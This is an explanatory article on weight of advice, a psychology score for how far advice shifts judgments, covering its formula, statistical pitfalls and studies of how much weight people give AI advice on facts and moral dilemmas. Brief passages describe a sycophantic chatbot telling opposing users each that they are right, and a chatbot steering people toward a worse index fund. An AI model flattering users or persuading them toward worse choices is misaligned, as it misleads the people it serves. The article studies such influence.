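# Weight of Advice as a Measure of AI Influence on Moral Judgment

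## What is weight of advice, and what does it usually show?

Weight of advice is a score psychologists use to measure how far one person's opinion moves another's. A participant answers a question, sees someone else's answer, and then answers again. The score is the change in the participant's answer divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice, so it is 0 if they keep their first answer and 1 if they adopt the advice outright. Most of the research uses questions of fact, such as dates, distances and calorie counts, and in most of it the advisor is another person. But the advisor can also be an algorithm, and the question can be a moral one, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise. The score is therefore an obvious candidate for measuring how far AI systems move the moral judgments of the people who consult them.

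### The design and the formula

Researchers measure weight of advice using the judge-advisor design. One person, the judge, makes the final decision, and the advisor gives an opinion but has no vote. Researchers usually trace the design to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The roles imply no difference in rank, so a friend who recommends a film counts as an advisor.

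*Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997) examined why people take advice at all. Harvey and Fischer trained participants to a low, medium or high level on a judgment task, then withdrew feedback and offered advice. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people dislike rejecting help completely. All judges took more advice from advisors who were more experienced than themselves. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as a way of sharing responsibility for a serious error. A person may therefore move toward advice out of politeness or caution as well as to get the answer right, and the score alone is not enough to tell these motives apart.

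Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, put egocentric discounting at the centre of their account: the tendency to give another person's opinion less weight than one's own. To measure it, researchers compare the judge's answer before the advice (the initial judgment) with the answer to the same question afterwards (the final judgment):

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

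*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) illustrates the procedure with a question about the year the Suez Canal opened. A participant guesses 1905, then learns that an advisor guessed 1830. If the participant's final answer is 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.27. Staying at 1905 would give a weight of 0, and switching to 1830 would give a weight of 1.

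The same calculation works for a moral question if participants answer with a number. Suppose Dana has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and her employer offers her a well-paid extra shift that day. This is an everyday dilemma, meaning a low-stakes moral conflict from ordinary life. Participants rate how acceptable it would be to take the shift, on a slider from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 100 (completely acceptable). Someone who starts at 30, reads advice recommending 80, and ends at 45 has moved 15 of the 50 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.30.

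Arithmetically the two cases are twins. What stands behind the numbers is different: the canal opened in 1869, and there is no such date for Dana. (The ratio also has faults that have nothing to do with morality, for instance when the advice lands so close to the first answer that the denominator nearly vanishes.)

### What people do with advice

In Yaniv's first study, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, with a small bonus for accuracy. For each question, a computer drew the advice at random from 50 estimates by comparable students. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 participants averaged below 0.5.

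That mean describes rather few of the individual answers. Of the 450 weights in the study, 58% were 0.3 or less after rounding and 22% were 0.7 or more. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) cites earlier experiments with a similar pattern. Judges picked one of the two estimates in close to half of all cases, averaged them in about a fifth, and used some other mixture in the rest. This matters to anyone worried about moral influence, because an average weight of 0.3 can come from ten people who each moved a little toward the advice, or from seven who ignored it and three who adopted it completely.

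How much people discount advice depends partly on what they know and how far the advice is from their own answer. The more accurate half of Yaniv's participants gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33. In a second study, with 48 participants, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from each person's own answer. Among the more knowledgeable, the weight fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.27 for intermediate advice and 0.17 for far advice. The less knowledgeable showed no such decline (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49). Yaniv suggests that people who know a subject take a distant opinion as a sign that the advisor is wrong, while people who don't know it doubt their own answer.

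*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), which covers 143 studies, reports that people usually shift their estimates about a third of the way toward the advice. The evidence that people discount advice was weaker when they chose between options instead of estimating a quantity. Participants frequently adopted advice on bets, mathematics problems and hypothetical managerial decisions. Moral judgments are often a choice between two verdicts, so the one-third figure may not apply to them.

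### Why people hold on to their first answer

Yaniv attributes this discounting to unequal access to reasons. The judge knows why she guessed 1905 but not why advisor K said 1830, so she sees more support for her own figure. This fits the finding that knowledgeable people discount advice more, since they can recall more evidence for their view. It also fits a result from Yaniv's third study, in which participants gave more weight to advice that pointed toward the correct answer than to advice that pointed away from it, although nobody had told them the answer. Presumably they recalled more evidence for the helpful advice.

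Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested how people use advice when they have no initial opinion of their own. Participants estimated the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates, but half of them saw only a letter in place of the food's name. Participants who knew the food kept their own first estimate in 52.5% of cases. Those who did not know it weighted the estimates they saw far more evenly and were more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories against 76, though they felt less confident. The gap remained in a follow-up that didn't ask anyone for a first estimate. Knowing the food's name was enough for people to form a view and lean toward the advice nearest to it, and almost everyone already has a view of that kind when they face a question about promises.

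Another explanation is anchoring, in which the first answer works as a starting point that biases how people search for further information. However, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* that anchoring effects typically fade quickly, whereas people still discount advice after doing several other tasks in between.

People may also discount advice because they think they are better judges than the advisor. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared this explanation with the access-to-reasons account. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's, despite identical feedback about past accuracy. According to Trouche and colleagues' account of the same experiment, participants did overrate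 themselves, but the discounting remained after a statistical correction for this. Removing the cues they had used to make their first estimate did not weaken the discounting either.

Trouche and colleagues then devised a harder test. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries and revised their answers after seeing those of another participant. On some questions the experimenters secretly swapped the labels, so that the participant's own earlier answer appeared as the advice and some other number appeared as "your previous answer". Participants who failed to notice the swap moved less than halfway to the supposed advice, though they should have moved most of the way if people cling to their answers because they remember good reasons for them. The weight was 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.26 in the second, where the substitute number was the participant's answer about a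 different country. Under time pressure it was 0.22.

Reasons may still play a part. In the first experiment, the weight on swapped questions was well above the 0.23 on ordinary ones, and remembered reasons could explain some of that difference. Trouche and colleagues suspect instead that a number feels truer to people who have already produced it once. More broadly, they propose that humans evolved to be cautious by default about what others tell them, because other people's interests rarely match their own exactly. They call this vigilant conservatism. The experiments support this proposal only by weakening the rival accounts, and they never vary the advisor's interests.

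Two of the accounts say that people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, or because they are wary until someone gives them grounds for trust. If either account is right, an advisor who gives arguments should get more weight than one who gives only a number. Trouche and colleagues cite several experiments in which exchanging arguments had that effect. A chatbot that answers a moral question will normally give reasons along with its verdict, whereas the classic figure of a third comes mostly from experiments in which the advisor gave only an estimate, as advisor K did with a date.

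### How large and how variable the effect is

The broadest summary, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. It included only studies that used the judge-advisor design and computed weight of advice by the standard formula or a variant of it. It did not cover decisions by groups or pairs, or choices between qualitatively different options. In 111 of the 129 datasets, judge and advisor had contact only through a computer.

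On average, participants moved 39% of the way to the advice. The experimenters' description of the advisor mattered most. Participants moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The descriptions had this effect whether or not they were accurate. Age, gender and how individualistic the participants' culture was made no detectable difference, although very few of the studies tested children or people over 65.

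Weight of advice varies widely around this average. Chance differences between samples accounted for less than 1% of the variance. About 57% came from differences between results from the same sample, and 43% from differences between studies. Together, these two sources give a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a true weight of 0.2 in one experiment and 0.55 in another would both be unremarkable. Even a single research team using one task, forecasting coffee sales, obtained weights of 0.51, 0.68 and 0.61 in three experiments. Bailey and colleagues also found signs that studies with low weights are missing from the literature. If so, the true average is somewhat below 39%.

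One of their comparisons looks directly relevant to morality. When participants had no useful information about the advisor, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on objective questions and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. The second figure is weak evidence that advice causes large shifts on moral questions, because that category combines matters of opinion with questions whose answers participants didn't know.

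Bailey and colleagues give stock forecasts and ratings of service providers as examples, but a stock forecast has a correct answer that becomes known later. Being unsure about next month's coffee sales is different from being sure that lying is wrong. Bailey and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with a contrary result, in which people took more advice on a hard factual question than on a matter of personal taste.

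### Where the benchmark of one half comes from

Researchers often treat 0.5 as the weight that people ought to give. The argument for it is statistical. Suppose that the judge's estimate and the advisor's both scatter around the true value, with independent errors and no systematic bias. Write σJ² for the variance of the judge's errors and σA² for the variance of the advisor's. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of the error in the final estimate is

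(1 − w)² σJ² + w² σA²

and this is smallest when

w = σJ² / (σJ² + σA²).

The best weight is 0.5 for two independent people of equal ability, or for two people whose abilities nobody can tell apart. In the first case, averaging their estimates halves the error variance, because one person's overestimate tends to offset the other's underestimate. If the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, as in an example from Bednarik and Schultze, the best weight rises to 0.75.

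Yaniv's students were close to that situation. Their first estimates were off by 56 years on average, and their advisors' estimates by 50. Because the true dates are known, Yaniv could also calculate the best weight for each answer, and the best weights averaged 0.44. In the Suez example, a weight of 36/75, or 0.48, would have moved the estimate from 1905 to the true date of 1869.

Even so, discounting advice reduced accuracy only modestly. When the participant and adviser are equally accurate, a weight of 0.27 achieves nearly four-fifths of the reduction in variance that would come from weighting both estimates equally. In Yaniv's data, the average error fell from 56.2 to 44.8 years after participants saw the advice. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have improved accuracy by only another 3 to 6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

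Every step of this argument needs a true value. An error is a distance from the truth, so without an agreed truth we cannot compare error variances or derive the best weight from them. When a participant puts Dana's case at 30 and the advisor puts it at 80, the experimenter cannot look up the right answer. There may well be one, and some people may know it, but the experiment has no agreed record of it to score anyone against. Averaging the judgments reduces random error even when they share a bias, but it brings the answer close to the truth only if they share little or none, and the moral judgments of a whole society can be biased in the same direction.

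Yaniv observes that people are entitled to different tastes, and that it is unclear how someone should combine their own preference with that of a friend or a professional advisor. Few people regard the wrongness of cruelty as they regard their choice of restaurant, but a similar problem arises when interpreting moral judgments. A weight of 0.3 on a moral slider shows how far someone moved towards the advice, but not whether they moved too little or too much. The phrase "egocentric discounting" should therefore not be taken to imply error here. How much weight moral advice deserves depends partly on whether people weigh the advisor's reasons or merely defer.

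### Moral judgments, moral values and two kinds of dilemma

A moral judgment is a verdict on a particular case, such as that Dana should keep her promise. A moral value is a lasting priority that shapes many verdicts, such as putting loyalty to friends above money. The slider measures the judgment. A participant who moves from 30 to 45 may have come to care less about loyalty, but may equally have realised that the friend can find other helpers, which would leave the priority unchanged. A change in the value should also show up in cases the advice never mentioned, such as a choice between working overtime and visiting a friend in hospital.

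The results also depend heavily on which cases the experimenter picks. In a sacrificial dilemma, harming one person would save several. The best-known example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In these dilemmas, utilitarian judgments, which follow the best overall outcome, conflict with deontological judgments, which follow rules, rights or duties. The conflict is very clear, but almost nobody ever faces such a dilemma.

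Everyday dilemmas like Dana's are messier, but people face them constantly and can look back on how they acted before. If Yaniv's result about knowledge extends to moral judgment, people should give advice more weight in an unfamiliar trolley case than in a familiar dilemma about keeping a promise. Experiments on historical dates cannot establish that, but they give a reason not to treat a large shift on a trolley case as evidence that the same person would easily be talked out of keeping a promise.

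## How can the score itself mislead?

Most of the faults in weight of advice come from its denominator, the distance between the advice and the participant's first answer. Suppose a participant rates Dana's extra shift at 80 on the acceptability slider and then reads advice that also recommends 80. The distance is zero, so the score is undefined. Experimenters who make up the advice can avoid this. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) computed each piece of advice from the participant's first answer, and in two of their experiments they kept it at least two years or two calories away. But an AI system that gives everyone the same recommendation will exactly match some users' first answers, and those users will have no score.

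Advice that nearly matches the first answer causes more trouble because the formula still returns a number. If someone moves from 50 to 56 after advice of 90, the weight is 6/40, or 0.15, and we would say they hardly listened. If the advice was 52, the same move gives a weight of 6/2, or 3.0, which is three times full adoption. If they had instead moved down to 48 after advice of 52, the weight would be −1.0.

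Probably nothing dramatic lies behind such scores. People rarely put a slider back in exactly the same place. Suppose that someone moves a fraction w of the way to the advice, and that some random wobble e then shifts their final answer a little. Their score is

weight of advice = w + e / (advice − initial judgment).

The score therefore becomes noisier as the advice gets closer to the participant's own answer. A typical 4-point wobble in the participant's hand can shift the score by 0.1 when the advice is 40 points away and by 2 when it is 2 points away.

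### Clipping and dropping

Researchers can handle impossible-looking scores in several ways, and their choice can affect the result more than anything the participants did. For example, suppose seven people rate Dana's case and then read advice recommending 80.

| Participant | First answer | Final answer | Distance to advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 45 | 50 | 0.30 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.00 |
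| C | 20 | 50 | 60 | 0.50 |
| D | 60 | 64 | 20 | 0.20 |
| E | 78 | 84 | 2 | 3.00 |
| F | 75 | 71 | 5 | −0.80 |
| G | 80 | 80 | 0 | undefined |

The mean weight of advice depends on how we treat unusual scores, and a researcher could defend any of the following four methods. All of them exclude G. If we leave the other six scores as they are, the mean is 0.53. If we clip them, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1, the mean falls to 0.33. If we instead exclude E and F because their scores lie outside that range, it is 0.25. If we exclude only people who started less than 5 points from the advice, which removes E but keeps F, it is 0.04.

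According to Hütter and Ache's *Seeking advice* (2016), many researchers clip extreme scores and consider this harmless if it affects fewer than 5% of trials. Hütter and Ache instead removed outliers by a statistical rule. In their first experiment, 35 students estimated the calories in 20 dishes and saw advice that differed from their own estimates by about 31 calories on some trials and about 242 on others. With outliers removed, the distant advice got more weight than the close advice (0.17 against 0.05), and the same was true in two further experiments. When they kept every trial, the effect of distance reversed in two of the three experiments. They report both results, but a reader who saw only one could not have guessed the other.

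Clipping also introduces its own bias. Suppose two people ignore advice that lies 10 points above their first answers, but one answer drifts up by 2 points and the other down by 2. Their scores are 0.2 and −0.2, and the mean is correctly zero. Clipping raises the negative score to 0, so the mean becomes 0.1 and random variation looks like influence. Among people who adopt the advice fully, clipping lowers the mean instead. This bias is tolerable in a study with few extreme scores, but not in one looking for a small effect of moral advice.

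A negative score may also reflect a real reaction to the advice. Somebody who dislikes being told by a chatbot that a promise to a friend counts for little may become more convinced that Dana should keep the promise. Clipping negative scores to zero records this as no reaction. Using absolute distances in the formula also loses information. Yaniv and Milyavsky do this in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, with an index of the weight people keep on their own answer. If the first answer is 1850 and the advice is 1880, final answers of 1870 and 1890 get the same score because both are 10 away from the advice, although the first stops short of it and the second overshoots it.

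These choices make little difference in some data. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people forecast municipal figures, such as the number of applications to a grant programme, with advice labelled as coming from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the weight of advice using four minimum distances, each with and without clipping. The mean weight was between 0.38 and 0.39 for the company's system, 0.41 for the personal assistant, and between 0.42 and 0.45 for the human expert. The forecasts ran on a scale up to 1,000, which left more room between first answers and advice than a 100-point moral slider does.

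### Near advice and far advice

Even with ample room, the score depends on how far the advice is from the person's first estimate. Yaniv's knowledgeable students gave less weight to dates far from their own than to near ones, and later researchers took this as the general rule. Schultze and colleagues suspected that Yaniv's three broad categories of distance had hidden a different pattern for near advice. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated the flying distances between pairs of European capitals. A computer then showed them estimates between 5% and 75% above or below their own, supposedly from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier study.

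The weight was low when the advice was nearest to the participant's first answer, rose steeply as the distance grew, and then declined slowly. Participants given the nearest advice kept their first answer about 80% of the time, presumably because they saw no practical difference between the two figures. The same curve appeared for calories and historical dates, and with advice up to 150% away. For an advisor of low standing, however, the decline was barely noticeable. The curve also fits Hütter and Ache's result, since their distant advice was only moderately distant by these standards.

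But Schultze and colleagues found that the shift itself, measured in kilometres or calories, kept growing as the advice got further from people's own estimates, usually in close to a straight line. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* similarly reports that far advice moved people further than near advice but received less weight. Suppose one chatbot gives moderate moral advice, 20 points from its users' views on average, and gets a weight of 0.4. Another takes extreme positions, 60 points away, and gets a weight of 0.2. The moderate chatbot has the higher weight of advice, but its users have moved 8 points and the extreme one's users have moved 12. Anyone worried about moral influence should care about the size of these shifts at least as much as the weights.

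Weight of advice can also miss the effect of advice that is close to a participant's own answer. Participants who kept their answer after seeing a similar one became more confident in it, and in the first experiment this gain disappeared once the advice was about 35 to 40% away. The weight in such cases is zero, even though the advice had an effect. This matters for research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to side with the view their user has expressed. A sycophantic chatbot that tells both Dana's critics and her defenders that they are right could make both groups more confident without affecting weight of advice. To detect this, an experimenter has to ask for confidence as well as a verdict.

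Distance also matters when people get several opinions at once, because they seem to ignore those furthest from their own. Yaniv and Milyavsky gave 170 students two, four or eight other estimates of historical dates. The students kept their first answer 38 to 40% of the time, although those answers were right less than 5% of the time. Yaniv and Milyavsky then compared several simple rules with the final answers. With four or eight opinions, the rule that fit best was to discard the one or two furthest from the participant's own and average the rest. With two opinions, the median fit slightly better.

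A second experiment by the same researchers, with 75 participants, shows how a summary score can miss this. Each participant saw one near and one far opinion, and in some trials the two lay on opposite sides of the participant's first answer. Yaniv and Milyavsky measured movement against the average of the two opinions. When the far opinion pointed away from the truth and the near one toward it, the average weight on people's own answer was 1.01, which indicates no influence. But regressions across the whole experiment showed that the near opinion did influence people. A chatbot that sets out the case for keeping a promise and the case for breaking it puts its users in a similar position. If a score treats the reply as a single point in the middle, it could easily be zero for people who had picked the side they liked.

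### Two ways to get 0.5

A mean weight of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that anyone moved halfway toward the advice, because many people either keep their own answer or adopt the adviser's. On a moral question, it could mean that half the people now hold the adviser's verdict.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a model, developed by Himmelstein, that separates picking an answer from averaging. It treats advice taking as two steps. A person first declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or decides to compromise, and only people who compromise go on to choose a weight in between. The probabilities of declining and adopting are

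P(decline) = e^a / (1 + e^a + e^b) and P(adopt) = e^b / (1 + e^a + e^b),

where a and b are weighted sums of whatever the researcher thinks relevant, such as the distance of the advice or the standing of the advisor. The remaining probability goes to compromise. A separate regression, designed for fractions, then predicts how far the compromisers move. Statisticians call this a hurdle model because an answer has to get past the all-or-nothing options before its size comes into play. The mean weight follows directly:

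mean weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight among compromisers.

Suppose 40% of people decline the advice, 10% adopt it and 50% go exactly halfway. The mean weight is 0.10 + 0.25, or 0.35, which is about the usual figure. Nobody in this example gives others' opinions roughly half as much weight as their own, although that is the natural reading of the mean.

Himmelstein and Budescu refitted older data to see which step was responsible for known effects. In Schultze and colleagues' data, people discounted advice close to their own answer because they declined it. But the general preference for one's own answer came from the compromisers, who stayed closer to their own figure than to the advisor's. In data from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), people gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to a person's. This difference arose in the first step, where participants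 were more likely to adopt the algorithm's figure whole. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first step as quick and the second as effortful, but this is an interpretation, since the equations contain no measure of effort.

The largest application of the hurdle approach so far is a meta-analysis presented at a conference in 2026. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied it to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the pattern differed greatly between studies and between people, and in some studies participants declined advice more often than they compromised. The studies used numerical judgments, so the balance could well be different for a yes-or-no moral verdict, which has no halfway point.

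The model is difficult to apply to a moral slider because it needs exact zeros and ones. A participant who enters 1905 as both the first and final answer has clearly declined the advice, but one who means to leave a slider at 30 and lets go at 31 is scored as having compromised. Treating final answers within 2 or 3 points of the first as unchanged seems sensible, provided the researcher fixes the margin before looking at the data. The model also can't handle scores below 0 or above 1, so researchers have to clip or drop them first. Clipping groups people who moved away from the advice with those who declined it.

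### Predicting the final answer instead

The ratio can be avoided altogether. A regression asks which single weight, applied to everybody's advice and first answers, best predicts their final answers. In the simplest version the weight is

w = sum of (distance × shift) / sum of (distance squared),

where the shift is the final judgment minus the initial one. As Liu and Sinchaisri point out, this equals an average of the individual ratios in which each ratio counts in proportion to its squared distance. That solves the problem of small denominators neatly. Among the seven people who rated Dana's case, E's absurd score of 3.0 now counts for 4 parts in 8,129, and G, whose score was undefined, adds zero to both sums and does no harm. The weight comes out at 0.32, with nothing clipped and nobody excluded.

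Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, developed this approach further and suggest that it would suit research on attitude change as well. The basic equations, which Rebholz (2023) sets out in an earlier conference poster, are

final judgment = w × advice + (1 − w) × initial judgment + error

w = average weight + person effect + item effect.

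The person effect is how much more or less a participant follows advice than the average participant. The item effect is how much more or less people follow advice on a given question than on the average question. If everybody follows advice readily on an unfamiliar trolley case but hardly at all on a case about a promise, the item effects capture that difference, and a researcher who happened to include many trolley cases is less likely to mistake the result for a fact about people in general. The model also treats error as random variation in the final answer, without dividing it by the distance between the initial answer and the advice.

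In *Time for an Update*, Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024) asked 297 people how likely various psychological hypotheses were to be true, for instance that hungry people are more cooperative than full ones. Participants answered on a slider, saw the results of between 4 and 12 invented studies, and answered again. The analysis treated the share of studies that supported the hypothesis as the advice. Weights varied far more between people (standard deviation 0.24) than between hypotheses (0.05). Schreiner and colleagues had deliberately chosen neutral topics, though, and weights would probably vary a good deal more between moral cases.

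Regression can change the conclusions of a study as well as its decimals. The averages from Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment put the human expert first and the company's AI system last. When they fitted a single regression weight for each source, the order changed:

| Advice labelled as coming from | Mean of individual weights | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|
| Company's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 |
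| Personal AI assistant | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Both columns are valid. Suppose five people start 20 points from the advice and ignore it, while five others start 60 points away and adopt it. The mean of their ratios is 0.5, which describes the average person. The regression weight is 0.9, because people who start further from the advice count for more. A milder version of this must have happened in Liu and Sinchaisri's data, with participants leaning more on the advice when it was further from their own forecast. The experiment can't reliably rank the sources anyway, because the regression weights were uncertain (0.42 to 0.79 for the company's system) and each source came with different tasks in a fixed order. Still, a headline such as "people trust AI advice more than human advice" can depend on which of the two calculations the researcher chose.

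The basic regression assumes that advice has the same weight at every distance, which the research on distance contradicts. Researchers can add distance to the equation, but then they have to guess the shape of the curve. Schreiner and colleagues found no effect of distance in their planned test, which assumed a straight line. They found the familiar rise and fall only in an unplanned analysis.

Regression can also separate the effects of the first answers and the advice only if the two vary independently enough. Yaniv and Milyavsky had this problem with their near and far opinions, because they had computed both from the participant's own answer. For the less knowledgeable participants, the regression coefficients showed near advice having more influence than far advice. Another index, based on how much the prediction worsens when an opinion is left out, showed the opposite order.

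A more basic assumption, which the ratio also makes, is that people would have repeated their first answer if nobody had advised them. Regression to the mean makes this doubtful, because extreme first answers tend to be followed by less extreme ones.

Regression also can't show whether people average or choose. If half the participants ignore the advice and half adopt it from the same distance, the regression weight is again 0.5. Person effects help somewhat, but the usual models assume that these follow a bell curve, which two clusters at 0 and 1 do not. Two analyses of data from Logg, Minson and Moore show how much the distinction between averaging and choosing can matter. Rebholz's regression suggests that laypeople gave algorithms more weight than humans, whereas experts made no distinction. In Himmelstein and Budescu's analysis, both laypeople and experts were more likely to adopt an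 algorithm's advice outright than a human's. Both results could be true if the experts who compromised moved less for the algorithm than for a human. A study of moral advice would benefit from plotting the individual scores first and then fitting both models.

### What a point on a moral slider means

Researchers built all of these methods mainly for quantities like kilometres and calories. Ratings on a moral acceptability slider differ from those quantities in two ways that changing the formula cannot fix.

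The response scale has ends, and on many moral questions people's answers cluster near them. If asked how acceptable it is, from 0 to 100, to torture a cat for fun, nearly everyone will answer 0. If the advice is also 0, nearly everyone's weight is undefined. If the advice is higher, answers can only move up, whether because of the advice or by random error, so the errors no longer cancel out. The ends also limit how far advice can be from the initial answer in each direction. Someone at 90 can receive advice at most 10 points higher but up to 90 points lower. An experimenter who compares permissive advice with strict advice on such a case is therefore also comparing near advice with far advice, and the weights would differ even if people were equally open to both.

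The findings about distance may not carry over to a scale with fixed ends either. Yaniv and Milyavsky note that when other researchers used probabilities, which must fall between 0 and 100%, people tended to average opinions rather than discard the distant ones. They suggest this is partly because open-ended scales produce more extreme answers, which are easier to dismiss. Schreiner and colleagues are also unsure whether the rise and fall found with open-ended estimates means the same thing on a slider with fixed ends.

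The other difference is that equal moves on the slider need not reflect equal changes in moral judgment, although weight of advice treats them as if they do. Ten kilometres is the same distance anywhere in Europe, but a move from 0 to 10 on the slider may be a move from "never" to "perhaps in an emergency", while a move from 45 to 55 may be little more than a change of mood.

Which of two people gave advice more weight can depend on how the answer scale is measured. Suppose Ann starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, reads advice recommending 50 and ends at 20. She has moved 15 of 45 points, a weight of 0.33. Ben starts at 50, reads advice recommending 95 and ends at 70. He has moved 20 of 45 points, a weight of 0.44, so he has apparently given the advice more weight. But steps near the ends of the scale may mean more than steps in the middle. A common way to express this is to replace each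 answer x with the logarithm of x/(100 − x). The same answers then give Ann a weight of 0.53 and Ben 0.29, so Ann has moved the larger share of the way. For probabilities, there is at least some basis for choosing a scale, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. For the acceptability of breaking a promise, nobody has an independent measure with which to judge whether the points or the logarithms are closer to the truth.

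People may also use the same slider differently. If someone stretches or shifts the whole scale, the ratio stays the same only if the advice stretches and shifts with it. An advisor may use 80 to express a view that Ann would express as 65. If she agrees with the advice completely and moves from 30 to 65, her weight of advice is 0.70 rather than 1, because she and the advisor use numbers differently. Verbal labels along the slider ("acceptable only in an emergency", "acceptable if the friend has other help") would reduce the problem, but the answers would then look less like numbers and more like a choice between positions.

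## How much weight do people give to AI advice, on facts and on morals?

Psychologists were measuring how people use algorithms' advice well before chatbots could give it. In 2019 experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore, people gave more weight to an algorithm's estimates than to another person's on subjects including body weight and romantic matches. Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation, in contrast to the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had reported in 2015, when people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

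The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2021) cites Logg and colleagues' observation that participants in the 2015 experiments also followed the algorithm more than a person until they saw it err. It adds that people find it harder to agree that moral advice was mistaken than that a forecast was. If so, a chatbot that advises Dana to take the extra shift will seldom make the visible errors that put people off algorithms.

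### Facts and forecasts

The algorithms in those experiments gave only an estimate, but a language model can also give reasons. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, tested whether reasons affect how much weight people give the advice. In total, 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects, read advice from a GPT model and could then change their answers. The weight they gave the advice did not depend significantly on whether it included a written justification, whether the advisor was labeled an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert", or whether the advice was correct. The result for justifications counts against the idea that people discount advice mainly because they can't see the reasons for it, although an exam question leaves less room for argument than a moral question about a promise.

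In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) tested chatbot advice given without reasons. Their 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 news articles, some written by people, some by an early language model, and some begun by a person and finished by the model. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw another estimate, and answered again. Their pay depended on accuracy. For 45 students, the other estimate came from GPT-4, which the researchers had told to reply with only a number. For the other 42, it came from a fellow student.

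The students gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than advice from their peers, although it was barely more accurate (off by 27.9 points on average, against 28.1). Their own average error fell from 29.7 to 26.6 points with ChatGPT's advice and from 28.7 to 27.3 with peers' advice. In a later experiment, Fu and Hanaki added advice from linguists, which also got more weight than peers' advice. It got less weight than ChatGPT's advice had in the main experiment, but more than ChatGPT's advice did in the later one. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI detection had changed between the two experiments.

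Fu and Hanaki also looked separately at whether students used the advice at all and, if they did, what share of the distance they moved toward it. When the advice was further from their first answer, students were more likely to use it, but those who did moved a smaller share of the distance. Together, these effects would make the weight of advice rise and then fall with distance, as Schultze and colleagues found for human advice.

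In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment, the researchers set every recommendation in advance and used "AI" only as a label. When participants saw advice from both the company's AI system and the personal AI assistant, they gave the company's system a weight of 0.37, the assistant 0.28 and their own initial forecast 0.35. The two AI advisors therefore had a combined weight of 0.65, although the company's system alone had only slightly more weight than the participant's own forecast and the assistant had less.

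Liu and Sinchaisri also required participants to type a code within a few seconds to get the personal assistant's advice. Participants obtained the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it. Weight of advice measures influence only on people who have seen the advice. If half the users of a system never ask it about a moral problem, an average weight of 0.4 among those who do is equivalent to 0.2 across all users.

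Live conversation with an AI may influence people more than advice displayed as a number. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisors with a financial incentive had a significantly smaller effect. These changes in an either-or choice can't be compared with a weight of 0.4.

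People might give AI advice either less or more weight on moral questions than on factual ones. Fu and Hanaki cite research by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) in which people relied less on algorithms for tasks they saw as subjective. Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, by contrast, found that people gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain questions. Neither finding is specifically about moral dilemmas.

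### A live chatbot and four moral dilemmas

Only one experiment, a bachelor's thesis, seems to have calculated weight of advice for a live chatbot's advice on moral dilemmas. In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, Oleksa (2026) tested at Leiden University whether a friendlier tone makes people follow a chatbot more. Oleksa reports the experiment's failures candidly, which makes the thesis useful to anyone planning a larger one. But with about 36 people per group, the experiment is too small to establish how much weight people give to moral advice from AI.

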